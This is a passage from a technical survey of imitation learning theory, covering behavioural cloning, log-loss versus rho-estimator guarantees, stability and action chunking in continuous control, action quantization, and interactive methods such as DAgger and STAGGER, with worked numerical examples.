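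Researchers have proposed several fixes. De Haan and colleagues train one network that works with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by querying the expert or by running the policy and observing its total reward. On two simple tasks, this search took only tens of episodes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets the previous action and needs only recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) set the starting state to work out which inputs to hide, and tested this on two small control problems. But according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any fix transfers to another form. The only general remedy it lists is to query the expert during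 the learner's own episodes, which is expensive.

### What the log loss prefers

Even without hidden information, a class that almost contains the expert can cause trouble. We might hope that the learner would at least find the best policy in the class. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues study how close it gets in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure error by D², the squared Hellinger distance from the log-loss proof, and look for guarantees of the form

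D²(learner) ≤ C · D²(best policy in the class) + statistical error.

The statistical error vanishes as the number of demonstrations grows. If the approximation factor C is 1, a learner with unlimited data does as well as the best policy in the class.

For the log loss, C can be as large as order H. If the best policy has D² = ε², minimising the log loss may give a policy with D² of order ε²H. With ε² = 0.001 and H = 1,000, this is of order 1, which guarantees almost nothing because D² never exceeds 2.

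A simplified version of their construction shows how this happens. Suppose each delivery takes 1,000 decisions, and one parcel in 2,000 is fragile. The expert drives in a careful style throughout a delivery with a fragile parcel and in the normal style otherwise. The class contains only two policies. Policy A matches the expert on ordinary parcels, but with a fragile one it chooses between the two styles with equal probability at every decision. Policy B matches the expert on fragile parcels, but with an ordinary one it makes a wrong first move 25% of the time.

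| | Episodes with an error | D² | Average log loss per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.05% | 0.001 | 0.347 |
| Policy B | 25% | 0.268 | 0.288 |

Minimising the log loss selects policy B, even with unlimited data. In an episode with a fragile parcel, policy A incurs a log loss of log 2, or 0.69, at each of the 1,000 decisions. This totals 693, or 0.347 averaged over all episodes. But a failed episode can reduce the reward by at most the reward range R, however many errors it contains. If a wrong first move forfeits the whole reward, policy B loses 0.25R of reward on average, whereas policy A loses at most 0.0005R.

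The horizon matters because the log loss counts every error in the rare episodes. With 100 decisions per episode, policy A's average loss would be only 0.035, and minimising the log loss would select it. A policy like B would have a lower loss only if it made a wrong first move in less than 3.4% of ordinary episodes. With 1,000 decisions, it can make a wrong first move in up to 29% of ordinary episodes and still have a lower loss than policy A.

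If policy A never chooses the careful style, its log loss becomes infinite at the first fragile parcel, although its D² is still 0.001. Without a lower limit on the probabilities that policies assign to the expert's actions, C can be arbitrarily large.

### How small can the factor be?

With unlimited computation, C can be a constant that doesn't depend on the horizon. Rohatgi and colleagues achieve this with the ρ-estimator, a method from statistics that compares policies in pairs. For each recorded episode, let L be the probability of the episode under one policy divided by its probability under a rival. The policy's score against that rival is

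(1 − √L) / (1 + √L).

Lower scores are better, and every score lies between −1 and 1. The learner adds up the scores over all recorded episodes and picks the policy whose highest total against any rival policy is lowest. As with the log loss, the environment's transition probabilities cancel, so the learner needs only the recorded episodes.

In the parcel example, policy A scores almost 1 against policy B when the parcel is fragile and −0.072 when it is ordinary. Its average score is −0.071, so the ρ-estimator chooses policy A. A fragile episode now counts once, no matter how many decisions it contains. The constant in the proof is 68, so D² is at most 0.068 when ε² = 0.001 and data are unlimited. However, the learner must search for the strongest rival to every candidate. A class of a million policies has about 500 billion pairs, and for neural networks the search is impractical.

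The second result concerns the log loss itself. If the expert never gives an action more than W times the probability that a policy in the class gives it, the approximation factor is of order H·log(W)/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Two changes remove the dependence on W and δ:

- **Smoothing** mixes a tiny share of the expert's probability into each candidate's probability before taking the logarithm, so that no single action can cause an enormous loss. This requires a record of the expert's probabilities. A large language model can supply them to a small one, but a human driver can't.
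- **Cross-validation** protects against unlucky datasets. Suppose a disastrous parcel is so rare that only 5% of datasets contain one. In those datasets, the log loss may reject an excellent policy. The learner therefore trains several candidates on separate parts of the data and uses the ρ-estimator to choose among them on the remaining parts. For δ = 0.05, about four candidates are enough, so the pairwise comparison is cheap.

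Together these changes reduce C to about H, ignoring logarithmic factors. They don't help in the parcel example, because smoothing barely changes a loss of 0.69 per decision.

The third result is that no method based on a separate loss for each decision can improve on a factor of order H in general. The proof covers any learner, including some interactive ones, that settles its policy for each decision in turn without looking at what the expert does later. It holds even if the learner knows the expert's exact probabilities up to that point. But in the proof's example, the best policy's D² is only 2^(−H), so for H = 1,000, multiplying it by 1,000 does no practical harm. The result rules out a better general factor, but it doesn't show that every such method performs badly, as the log loss does in the parcel example.

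### The cryptographic barrier

A better algorithm might still achieve a small factor in a reasonable running time. Rohatgi and colleagues study whether one exists for autoregressive linear models. These models generate text one token at a time, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features of the text so far. When this class of models contains the expert, gradient ascent on the log likelihood learns the expert efficiently.

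The fourth result is that, under misspecification, no efficient algorithm can make C much smaller than a power of H if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The assumption concerns learning parity with noise, a problem in which someone secretly picks some positions in a string of bits. Each example consists of a random string and a label for whether the chosen positions contain an odd or even number of ones, but some labels are wrong. The task is to tell such examples from pure noise, and cryptographers assume that this takes an impractically long time for long strings. Rohatgi and colleagues encode this problem in a text-generation problem by spreading its faint signal over H tokens. A learner with a small enough C would detect the signal and so solve the original problem.

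The result leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could reach a factor such as √H. It also doesn't apply when the learner can see the expert's probabilities, so copying a large language model may be easier than copying a person.

When there are only two possible tokens, the learner can use more computation to improve accuracy. It splits the sequence into blocks of K tokens and uses a version of the ρ-estimator to learn each block as a unit. Each block contributes a constant factor, so combining the H/K blocks gives C of order H/K. For any fixed K, the running time is polynomial in H, but it grows very quickly with K. To reduce C to order H^(2/3), the learner needs blocks of length H^(1/3) and a running time of roughly e^(H^(2/3)). For H = 1,000, that means blocks of 10 tokens, C of about 100 and about 10⁴³ steps, ignoring constants. This algorithm is therefore impractical, though the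 idea of learning in blocks might still be useful in practice.

### Measuring the shortfall in reward

D² also counts departures from the expert that don't affect the reward. If the operator chooses between the two equally long corridors based on who is at reception, a learner that can't see reception will take the other corridor in about half of all episodes, but it may still deliver every parcel on time.

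Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use a measure based on reward instead. In their setting, the learner can practise in the environment but can't query the expert. At each of the expert's states, they compare how much the best possible action would improve on the learner's current policy with how much the best policy in the class would. The average difference, for the worst combination of current policy and reward function, is the policy completeness error κ. In the corridor example, κ can be zero if the reward class contains only rewards for fast delivery, but will be larger if the class also contains a reward for greeting a particular receptionist.

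Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between two steps. A critic chooses a reward that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner then improves its policy for that reward, starting its practice from states in the demonstrations. With unlimited demonstrations and at most one point per decision,

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ H·κ + H²·ω + H·√(log|F|/m).

Here ω is the error left by each round of policy improvement, m is the number of rounds, and F is the class of rewards, which must contain the true one. More practice reduces ω and more rounds reduce the last term, but neither changes κ, which depends only on the task and the two classes. The misspecification term grows only linearly with H, but the largest possible return is also H, so the bound is useful only if κ is well below 1. With 100 decisions and κ = 0.05, misspecification adds at most 5 points to the gap.

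A condition of this kind is necessary. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs problems where the expert is outside the class but some policy in the class achieves the same return. To come within 1/4 of the optimal return, an algorithm may need about 2^H queries to a simulator or to the expert's action values. For H = 100, this is about 10³⁰ queries.

Starting from the expert's states can also waste practice if the learner can't reach them. A robot gains nothing from learning to place a ball in a basketball hoop from just below the rim if it can't jump that high. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting states from a weaker policy that the learner can carry out. They prove that this helps when these states cover enough of the states that the best achievable policy visits.

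In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route. GUITAR, starting from states along a route the robot could follow, was the only interactive method that solved the maze. In other tasks, the learner had different limb lengths and joint ranges from the expert. GUITAR learned faster on these than a method that always started from the beginning, and behavioural cloning did poorly throughout. These tests favoured GUITAR, because the extra states in the main experiments came from an optimal policy for the learner's own body, and an engineer would rarely have such a policy.

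### Telling misspecification from unstable training

A learner can also perform badly even when its class contains the expert and it has plenty of data. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to copy an expert network that controls Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. They used 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, and the learner's class included networks of the expert's kind. The held-out loss fell smoothly during training, but in rollouts, where the learner controls the robot, the return swung sharply, sometimes from one weight update to the next. The swings continued even when every training step used fresh demonstrations.

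Block and colleagues trace the swings to gradient noise. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, so the weights keep jittering. This barely affects the prediction of any single action, but over hundreds of steps the robot's movements can amplify a tiny difference until the robot falls. Larger batches and smaller updates reduced the swings but slowed training. Using a running average of the weights as the policy needed less computation. It reduced the swings in every setup they tested and never hurt performance.

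Similar behaviour appeared in a language model with 270 million weights, trained on children's stories. Versions of the model only one update apart sometimes continued the same story in different ways. Small changes in the weights can therefore change the course of a long text, but this result doesn't show that they make the text worse.

The held-out loss and the rollouts together can help an engineer tell these problems apart.

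| Cause | Held-out loss | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Too few demonstrations | Falls as data are added | Improve as data are added |
| Class too small for the expert | Levels off above the expert's own loss | Stay poor at successive updates |
| Hidden information, with history as a substitute | Low, often lower than without history | Stay poor, with the learner repeating its own mistakes |
| Gradient noise | Low and falling smoothly | Swing between successive updates, and steady when the weights are averaged |

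The case in the second row is the hardest to recognise. Policy B's loss levels off at 0.288 per episode, which is only 0.0003 per decision and easy to mistake for zero. A human expert's own loss is also unknown, because people don't always act the same way in the same situation. So if the loss stops falling, the policy class may be too small, or the expert may just be unpredictable.

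## When actions are continuous

When a deterministic expert's actions are real numbers, such as steering angles or joint torques, even a nearly perfect learner can disagree with the expert at every decision. Neither counting disagreements nor the Hellinger distance then gives a useful bound. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show this with an easy learning problem. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the expert's action never changes by more than the state does. From n exact examples, the learner can reduce its typical error to order 1/n, but in the worst case it has zero probability of matching the expert's action exactly, however large n is.

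The obvious repair is to measure how far the learner's action is from the expert's. Suppose that changing an action by a distance z changes the learner's action value by at most L·z. The performance difference lemma, in the version with the expert's states and the learner's values, then gives

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ L · E Σₕ (distance between the two actions at decision h).

The difficulty is now in L, which depends on what a small deviation does to the rest of the episode.

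### Open-loop and closed-loop stability

Let x be the delivery robot's sideways distance from the centre of a walkway, and suppose that

next x = 1.1x + a.

If two robots start slightly apart and execute the same list of actions, the distance between them grows by 10% per decision. After 100 decisions it is about 13,800 times as large, so a gap of 0.1 millimetres grows to about 1.4 metres. If both robots instead follow the policy a = −0.2x, the system becomes next x = 0.9x, and the distance shrinks by 10% per decision. Even if a robot makes an error of size ε at every decision, the effects of earlier errors shrink, and the total deviation is at most ε(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10ε.

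A system is open-loop stable if deviations fade when the actions are fixed in advance. It is closed-loop stable with a given policy if they fade when that policy chooses the actions in response to the state. The walkway system is unstable in open loop and stable in closed loop. The reverse can also happen. The system next x = 0.9x + a is open-loop stable, but with the policy a = 0.2x it becomes next x = 1.1x, and deviations grow.

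The theory uses a strong form of stability, with constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1. For any two starting states and any two lists of actions,

deviation after t decisions ≤ C·ρᵗ·(initial deviation) + C·Σₖ ρ^(t−k)·(difference between the actions at decision k).

C allows a deviation to grow for a while before it fades. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is stable in this sense under the learner's policy, then L is at most C(2 + K)/(1−ρ), where K is the most that the learner's action can change per unit change in state. The bound assumes that the reward per decision changes by at most one point per unit. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and K = 1, L is at most 30 at any horizon.

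This condition applies to the learner's policy, which can violate it even when the expert is stable. An engineer who knew the dynamics could consider only policies that stabilise them, but in offline imitation the dynamics are usually unknown.

### How imitation can destabilise a stable system

Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks that look harmless. The dynamics are smooth, deterministic and stable, both in open loop and with the expert's policy, and the expert is smooth and deterministic too. They consider learners with simple policies, meaning that the action depends only on the current state, its average varies smoothly with the state, and any random noise has the same distribution everywhere. Let ε be the error that supervised learning can achieve on the expert's states. For every method that produces simple policies, some task in the family makes the learner's expected loss at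 least a constant times

min(1.05^H · ε, a fixed threshold).

The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for H = 100 and about 17,000 for H = 200. The threshold falls as the allowed policies become less smooth. The result applies to every offline method, even one that has access to the reward, because the proof uses only the form of the final policy.

At the heart of the proof are two systems that the demonstrations can't tell apart. The state is a pair of numbers (x, y) and the action is a pair (a, b). With one choice of the paper's parameter, the systems are:

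| | Next x | Next y |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.25x + 0.375y + a | −0.375x + 0.5y + b |
| System 2 | −0.9375x + 0.375y + a | 0.5y + b |

Without any action, both systems return to zero from every state. In each system, the expert cancels any nonzero x in one step. But in these demonstrations x starts at zero, and the expert keeps it there by playing a = −0.375y and b = 0, while y halves at every decision. The recordings from the two systems are identical, and none shows how the expert reacts to a nonzero x.

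A learner that copies a = −0.375y must also react to x, say by adding kx. The copied part cancels the influence of y on x, which leaves next x = (1.25 + k)x in system 1 and next x = (−0.9375 + k)x in system 2. For x to shrink, k must lie between −2.25 and −0.25 in system 1 but between −0.0625 and 1.9375 in system 2, so no k works for both. The best compromise, k ≈ −0.16, lets x grow by 9.4% per decision in either system, or about 7,800-fold over 100 decisions.

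In the full construction, the first small error in x comes from a separate group of starting states, where the expert follows a curve too complicated to learn exactly from n examples. The learner could keep this error from growing by doing nothing, since both systems are stable on their own. But it would then deviate from the expert in states that the demonstrations cover, and this loss accounts for the threshold in the bound.

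More complicated policies can avoid this growth in error. Suppose the next x is either 1.1x + a or −1.1x + a, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy with memory can work out the sign from one transition and cancel x from then on. A policy without memory can set a to 1.1x or −1.1x with equal probability at each decision. Half the time x becomes zero and stays there, and otherwise it grows by a factor of 2.2. If x starts at 0.001 and the loss can't exceed 1, the average loss at any later decision is never more than about 0.002, because large deviations are rare. Randomness can therefore help a learner imitate an expert who never randomises. For a broad class of smooth policies with this kind of randomness, Simchowitz and colleagues prove only a weaker lower bound, in which the growth stops earlier.

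### Unstable systems and well-spread demonstrations

No choice of policy helps if the system may be unstable in open loop. For any offline algorithm, even one whose policies use memory and arbitrary randomness, there is a smooth task with a stabilising expert on which the loss is at least a constant times min(2^H · ε, 1). An error of one in a million can reach the cap within 20 decisions. The proof requires a state with many dimensions, about 43 for H = 100. In one dimension, the coin toss and the policy with memory still work.

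Well-spread demonstrations can help, however. Simchowitz and colleagues call demonstrations well spread if the probability density of the expert's states changes only gradually, except near edges that the expert rarely visits. If the learner's policy is smooth and close to the expert's on states distributed this way, it must also be close on neighbouring ones. In the example with two systems, demonstrations that started from a range of x values would have shown how the expert reacts to x.

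With well-spread demonstrations, smooth policies and a stabilising expert, ordinary behavioural cloning has a gap of at most a constant times

H · d · C²/(1−ρ)² · (training error + a term for the edges),

where d is the number of state dimensions. The system needn't be stable in open loop. For H = 100, d = 2, C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the factor in front of the bracket is 20,000 even before the constant. The theorem rules out exponential growth, but will rarely give an engineer a useful number.

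### A test on the hard system

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained several kinds of policy on a four-dimensional version of their construction, using 8,192 demonstrations and episodes of up to 32 decisions. They measured the largest deviation in a direction where the expert stays at zero.

Squared-loss cloning, which trains a network to output one action as close as possible to the expert's, did worst. Its deviation compounded over the episode and rose during training, even though the held-out loss fell. A diffusion policy did better. It turns random noise into an action through a series of learned corrections, so its randomness can depend on the state. Diffusion policies that executed actions in blocks of 4 or 8, without observing the state in between, did better still, and their deviation did not grow exponentially.

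Purely random actions produced smaller final deviations than any trained policy. They caused larger deviations at first, but the stable system kept these from growing. The comparison favours random actions because the measure ignores how well a policy matches the expert in the demonstrated states. The ranking of the trained policies supports the theory, but it comes from a system designed to make smooth cloning fail, and the ranking may differ on ordinary robot tasks.

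### Action chunking

Most large robot policies now use action chunking, which means executing a block of predicted actions without observing the state in between. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking can prevent error from growing exponentially if the system is open-loop stable. The learner can't react to its own deviation until the next chunk starts, so the stable dynamics have time to shrink it.

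A simplified calculation shows how long a chunk has to be. Let C = 1, let the learner's action change by at most as much as the state does, and suppose the effect of a deviation on the planned actions fades at the rate ρ over the chunk. By the definition of stability, a chunk of ℓ actions multiplies a deviation by at most

ρ^ℓ + ℓ·ρ^(ℓ−1).

For ρ = 0.5, this is 1.5 for single actions but falls below 1 with chunks of three. For ρ = 0.9, it falls below 1 only with chunks of 35, more than a third of a 100-decision episode. Zhang and colleagues describe the required lengths as small because they grow only logarithmically with C and with how strongly the policy reacts. But the lengths also grow as ρ approaches 1, and a robot that executes 35 actions without checking new observations can't respond if someone steps into the corridor.

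When the chunks are long enough, the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's episodes is at most the learner's squared error on the demonstrations times a constant that doesn't depend on the horizon. The theorem also requires the learned chunks to be ones that a policy would produce while stabilising some simulated system. That system may differ from the real one, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that any such system exists.

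Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. Executing longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, whereas predicting long chunks but executing only the first action helped much less. The policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards them, which tends to make the system open-loop stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

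Stability may not be the main reason that chunking works on real tasks. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every decision but base it on an observation from several decisions earlier. The table gives success rates in per cent. Libero-90 is a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, and Square involves fitting a nut onto a peg.

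| Task | Single actions | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Lazzati and colleagues offer three explanations:

- **Pauses.** People often pause before changing direction, for example after grasping a drawer handle. A policy that sees only the current state can't tell how long the pause has lasted, but an older observation helps to time the next move.
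- **Older observations.** An earlier state contains less of the learner's accumulated error. If the dynamics neither shrink nor enlarge deviations by themselves, errors can grow like 2^H with single actions, but at most like (k+1)^(H/k) with either chunks or delays of length k. For H = 100 and k = 10, this reduces the factor from about 10³⁰ to 2.6 × 10¹⁰, which is still far too large for a useful guarantee.
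- **Averaging over delays.** A network trained on chunks learns to predict each action from many different delays, much like an ensemble of separate networks. Choosing the delay at random at every decision uses all of these predictions, and on Tool Hang it recovered most of the advantage of chunking.

The success of delayed policies fits the general idea that a learner does better when it reacts less directly to its own recent errors. Longer blind execution is a weaker explanation, since these policies receive a new observation at every decision.

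### Adding noise while the expert acts

For systems that are unstable in open loop, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. The expert chooses an action and the robot executes it with a small random disturbance, but the dataset contains the action the expert intended. The expert then has to correct the resulting deviations, which shows the learner how to do so. In the example with two systems, the noise would push x away from zero, and the expert's next action would reveal which of the two systems the robot was in.

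The noise doesn't need to cover every possible state, because it enters the system through actions, just as the learner's errors do. The noise therefore spreads the demonstrations most in the directions where the system amplifies errors most.

The guarantee assumes smooth dynamics, smooth policies for both expert and learner, and an expert that stabilises the system. Half of the demonstrations have noise and half don't. If the noise has size σ and σ is below a limit set by the smoothness, the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's episodes is at most a constant times

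(H/σ²) · (squared error on the mixed demonstrations).

Halving the noise makes this factor four times as large, so within the limit, more noise is better.

The results depend on how the noise is added and recorded. If the recording keeps the disturbed action, the learner is trained to imitate the noise, which ruined performance on HalfCheetah at high noise levels. If every demonstration has noise, the expert's path shifts slightly, and an error of order σ⁴ can remain even with a lot of data. When done correctly, adding noise improved performance on HalfCheetah about as much as methods that query the expert over several rounds. These experiments used trained networks as experts, and a human operator may find it harder to give good corrections while the robot is being jolted. Zhang and colleagues also caution that equal noise in all directions may not suit very dexterous tasks.

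### Rounding actions to a grid

Another approach is to make the actions discrete, so that the log loss applies again. Many robot policies built on language-model architectures divide each action dimension into bins and predict the bin as a token. If ε_q is the largest distance between an action and the centre of its bin, rounding causes an error of up to ε_q at every decision, and more demonstrations don't reduce this error.

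*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* bounds the combined effect. For a stochastic expert, with at most one point per decision, the gap is at most of order

H·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + H²·ε_q.

For H = 100 and ε_q = 0.001, the second term is 10 points out of 100, ignoring constants. The bound assumes policy realisability for the rounded expert and a version of open-loop stability that allows for random dynamics. It also assumes that every policy in the class changes its action probabilities only gradually as the state changes, so a policy that has drifted slightly off the expert's path still behaves almost as it would on the path.

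A deterministic expert can't meet the last condition, because its rounded action jumps from one bin to the next with certainty. The theory therefore allows jumps of a few bins and instead limits how strongly the expert reacts to the state. In the system next x = 0.9x + a, an error repeated at every step can add up to ten times its size, so the expert's action must change by less than a tenth of any change in x, which is too little to destabilise the system. Under such a limit, the rounding term grows only linearly with H.

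The choice of bins also matters. Some systems learn their representative actions from the demonstrations, which keeps the average rounding error small on the expert's data. But an action that is rare in the data may be far from every representative. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* constructs a stable task in which a learned set has a tiny average error, yet the expert loses a constant fraction of the largest possible return when its actions are rounded. A fixed grid avoids this because it limits the error for every action.

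The paper also gives a method that reduces the rounding term to order H·ε_q without requiring smooth policies. The learner trains a model of the dynamics, uses it to simulate a whole episode from the starting state, and then executes the resulting actions as a single chunk, without observing any later states. The model class must be able to represent the true dynamics with rounded actions.

### What a robot builder can check

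A builder can test open-loop stability by disturbing one action, replaying the rest of the recorded actions and measuring whether the deviation fades. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) applies this test to 12 simulated manipulation tasks. A state counted as clearly stable if the fitted trend implied that the deviation at least halved over 24 steps, and as clearly unstable if it at least doubled. In each task, at most 5.5% of the demonstration states were clearly stable and 3% to 31% were clearly unstable. The rest showed no clear change.

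The result depends on the number of steps over which stability is measured. On Tool Hang, 66% of the demonstrated states were unstable over 8 steps but only 31% were unstable over 24, because deviations grew quickly at first and then levelled off. The definition of stability allows temporary growth, so these measurements don't rule out stability. But they give little evidence of the steady shrinking that the chunking theorem relies on, even though chunking works well on this task.

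Goyal also let the trained policies choose a new action at every step after the disturbance. This often stopped deviations from clearly growing, but rarely made them shrink. A builder can run the same test on any trained policy to check directly for the condition that keeps L small. Either test covers only the states and disturbances the builder tries.

| Guarantee | What a builder can set or measure | What a builder has to assume |
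|---|---|---|
| Well-spread demonstrations | Range of starting states, expert's recovery from small pushes | Gradual density in every state dimension, smooth policies |
| Action chunking | Executed chunk length, fading of deviations at tested states | Fading everywhere else, chunks consistent with a stable simulated system |
| Noise during demonstrations | Noise size, undisturbed labels, share of noisy episodes, expert's recovery | Smooth dynamics and policies |
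| Rounded actions | Bin width, fading of deviations at tested states | Realisability, limits on how fast policies change with the state |

The noise guarantee is the easiest to check because collecting the data already tests whether the expert can recover. Its weak point is the assumption of smooth dynamics, which fails when a gripper makes or loses contact with an object.

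## Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Recordings of the expert don't show how to recover from the learner's mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) to collect the missing examples interactively.

### How DAgger works

For the delivery robot, the procedure is:

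1. The expert drives for a few episodes, and the learner trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot drives with its current policy. At every state it reaches, the expert names the action it would take there, but the robot carries out its own.
3. The learner adds these labelled states to the data and trains a new policy on everything collected so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

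In the two-decision delivery task, the expert would label the loading bay "ramp" after the robot's first mistaken visit, so the robot would no longer have to guess there.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, more laps of human driving did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 laps of training, DAgger's policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, where it had no example to follow. DAgger collected labels in those places, and its Mario learned to get free.

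### The reduction to online learning

In the performance difference lemma with the learner's states and the expert's values, a wrong action costs only what it would if the expert took over immediately afterwards. The recoverability parameter μ is the largest such cost in any state:

μ = max [Qₕ(x, expert's action) − Qₕ(x, a)],

where Q is the expert's action value. In the two-decision task, the wrong turn costs 4 points and the stairs cost 6, so μ = 6. On the raised walkway, where a fall is permanent, μ is as large as H. If the robot could climb back within one decision, μ would be about 1.

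Let ε be the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert on the learner's own states. Then

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ μ·H·ε.

This bound has μ where the classical bound for cloning has R. But ε is harder to control than in cloning, because the states the learner visits change whenever its policy does. A retrained policy may fix every old mistake and still reach states that the expert has not labelled.

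Ross and colleagues solve this by treating training as a game played in rounds. In round i, the learner chooses a policy πᵢ and then receives a loss function ℓᵢ, which gives any policy's error rate on the states that πᵢ visited. The learner's regret is the average of its own losses ℓᵢ(πᵢ) minus the average loss of the single policy that has the lowest average loss over all rounds. Many online learning algorithms drive the regret to zero even if an opponent picks the loss functions. Retraining on all past data also does this if the loss is strongly convex, such as squared error with a penalty on large weights.

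This helps because ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is the error of πᵢ on its own states, which is the ε in the bound. If the regret is small and some policy in the class fits all the labelled states well, the learner's policies have a small ε on average, so at least one of them does too. If no policy in the class fits those states well, the guarantee is weak. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that DAgger's bounds depend on the loss achievable at the visited states and don't guarantee performance from a given amount of data.

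*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) analyses STAGGER, a variant in which the expert labels only one randomly chosen state per episode. Suppose the policy class Π is finite, contains the expert's policy, and consists only of deterministic policies. The learner keeps every policy that agrees with all labels so far, and at each decision it follows one of them, drawn afresh at random. If a share p of the remaining policies agrees with the next label, the learner's chance of a wrong action at that state was 1−p, and the label multiplies the number of remaining policies by p. The expert's policy is never removed, so the product of these factors is at least 1/|Π|, and the sum of −log p is at most log|Π|. Since 1−p never exceeds −log p, the chances of a wrong action at the labelled states also add up to at most log|Π|, however long training lasts.

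With a million policies, that is 13.8 expected mistakes at labelled states over the whole of training. Averaged over n rounds, ε is at most log|Π|/n. A learner that picks one of its n policies at random for each new episode therefore has an average gap of at most

μ·H·log|Π| / n.

Li and Zhang's high-probability version adds 2 log(1/δ) to log|Π|.

### When queries reduce the number of episodes

With one point per decision and μ = 1, DAgger's bound is of the same order as the log-loss guarantee for cloning. Foster, Block and Misra prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a better analysis of DAgger could not improve this order. For any n and H, they construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner has an average gap of at least order H/n. This holds even if μ = 1 and the learner knows the transition probabilities and can query the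 expert in all n episodes.

In a variation on the sticker example, one parcel in 1,000 carries a sticker that determines whether the robot should keep left or right for the whole episode, and each decision on the correct side earns a point. If the sticker is missing from all 1,000 training episodes (again a 37% chance), the robot has to guess, and a wrong guess loses all 100 points, although an expert who took over at any moment would stop the losses. The average loss is 0.001 × 0.37 × 0.5 × 100, or about 0.018 points. Queries don't help, because the learner can't ask about a parcel it has never received.

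The result is different when each decision has its own policy. For this case, Foster, Block and Misra analyse a version of DAgger with log loss and obtain

μ · Σₕ log(|Πₕ|·H/δ) / n,

where Πₕ is the class of policies for decision h. The logarithms of the separate classes add up to log|Π|, so the leading term is μ·log|Π|/n, without the factor H.

Take a lookup table with 50 states, 4 actions and 100 decisions. Each decision has log|Πₕ| = 50·log 4, or about 69, and so log|Π| is about 6,930. With R = 100 and μ = 1, and ignoring constants, the leading terms are:

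| Data | Leading term | Value | Episodes for a gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | R·log\|Π\|/n | 693,000/n | 139,000 |
| Queries | μ·log\|Π\|/n | 6,930/n | 1,390 |

For δ = 0.05, the remaining log(H/δ) terms add about 11% to the second row.

The factor of 100 is a real difference between the two kinds of data. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that queries reduce the gap on lookup tables to order μ|S|H/n, below their |S|H²/n limit for recordings alone. With queries, the expert labels the state the learner reaches at decision 60 in every episode, which improves the table for that decision at the states the learner visits. If mistakes are permanent, μ is of order H and the advantage of queries disappears.

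Practical learners almost always share weights across decisions, so the first result is more relevant to them. However, it is a worst-case result, and queries can still help on particular problems. Foster, Block and Misra give an example where exploration helps. The equivalent in the sticker problem would be to add a storeroom where the two candidate experts turn in different directions. The true expert never goes there, and neither does DAgger, because it only runs policies that resemble the expert. A learner that deliberately drives to the storeroom and queries the expert there can identify the expert within a few episodes. Queries can also loosen the requirements on what the learner must be able to represent. Viano and colleagues give an interactive method that only has to represent the expert's action value, not its policy.

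### Counting labels instead of episodes

In the lower bound of order H/n, n is the number of episodes, and a person may have to provide 100 labels in one episode of DAgger. STAGGER achieves the same bound with one label per episode. For a million policies, H = 100, μ = 1 and δ = 0.05, STAGGER needs about 400 labels to guarantee a gap of at most 5 points. Log-loss cloning needs about 670 demonstrations, or 67,000 recorded actions, for the same guarantee.

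Recording an action usually takes less effort than answering a query, since the expert only has to do the job. Li and Zhang let a query cost C times as much as a recorded action. Ignoring constants, STAGGER has the better guarantee if C is well below R/μ. In the example R/μ is 100, so STAGGER would still have the better guarantee at C = 10. If falls are permanent, μ = R and STAGGER loses this advantage. The comparison also doesn't count the effort of practice, although someone may have to stand next to the robot for all 400 episodes.

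Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots, using trained networks as experts and 1,000 decisions per episode. With half as many labels, it matched or beat cloning on several robots. The gains were smaller on the two easier tasks. These robots have continuous actions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

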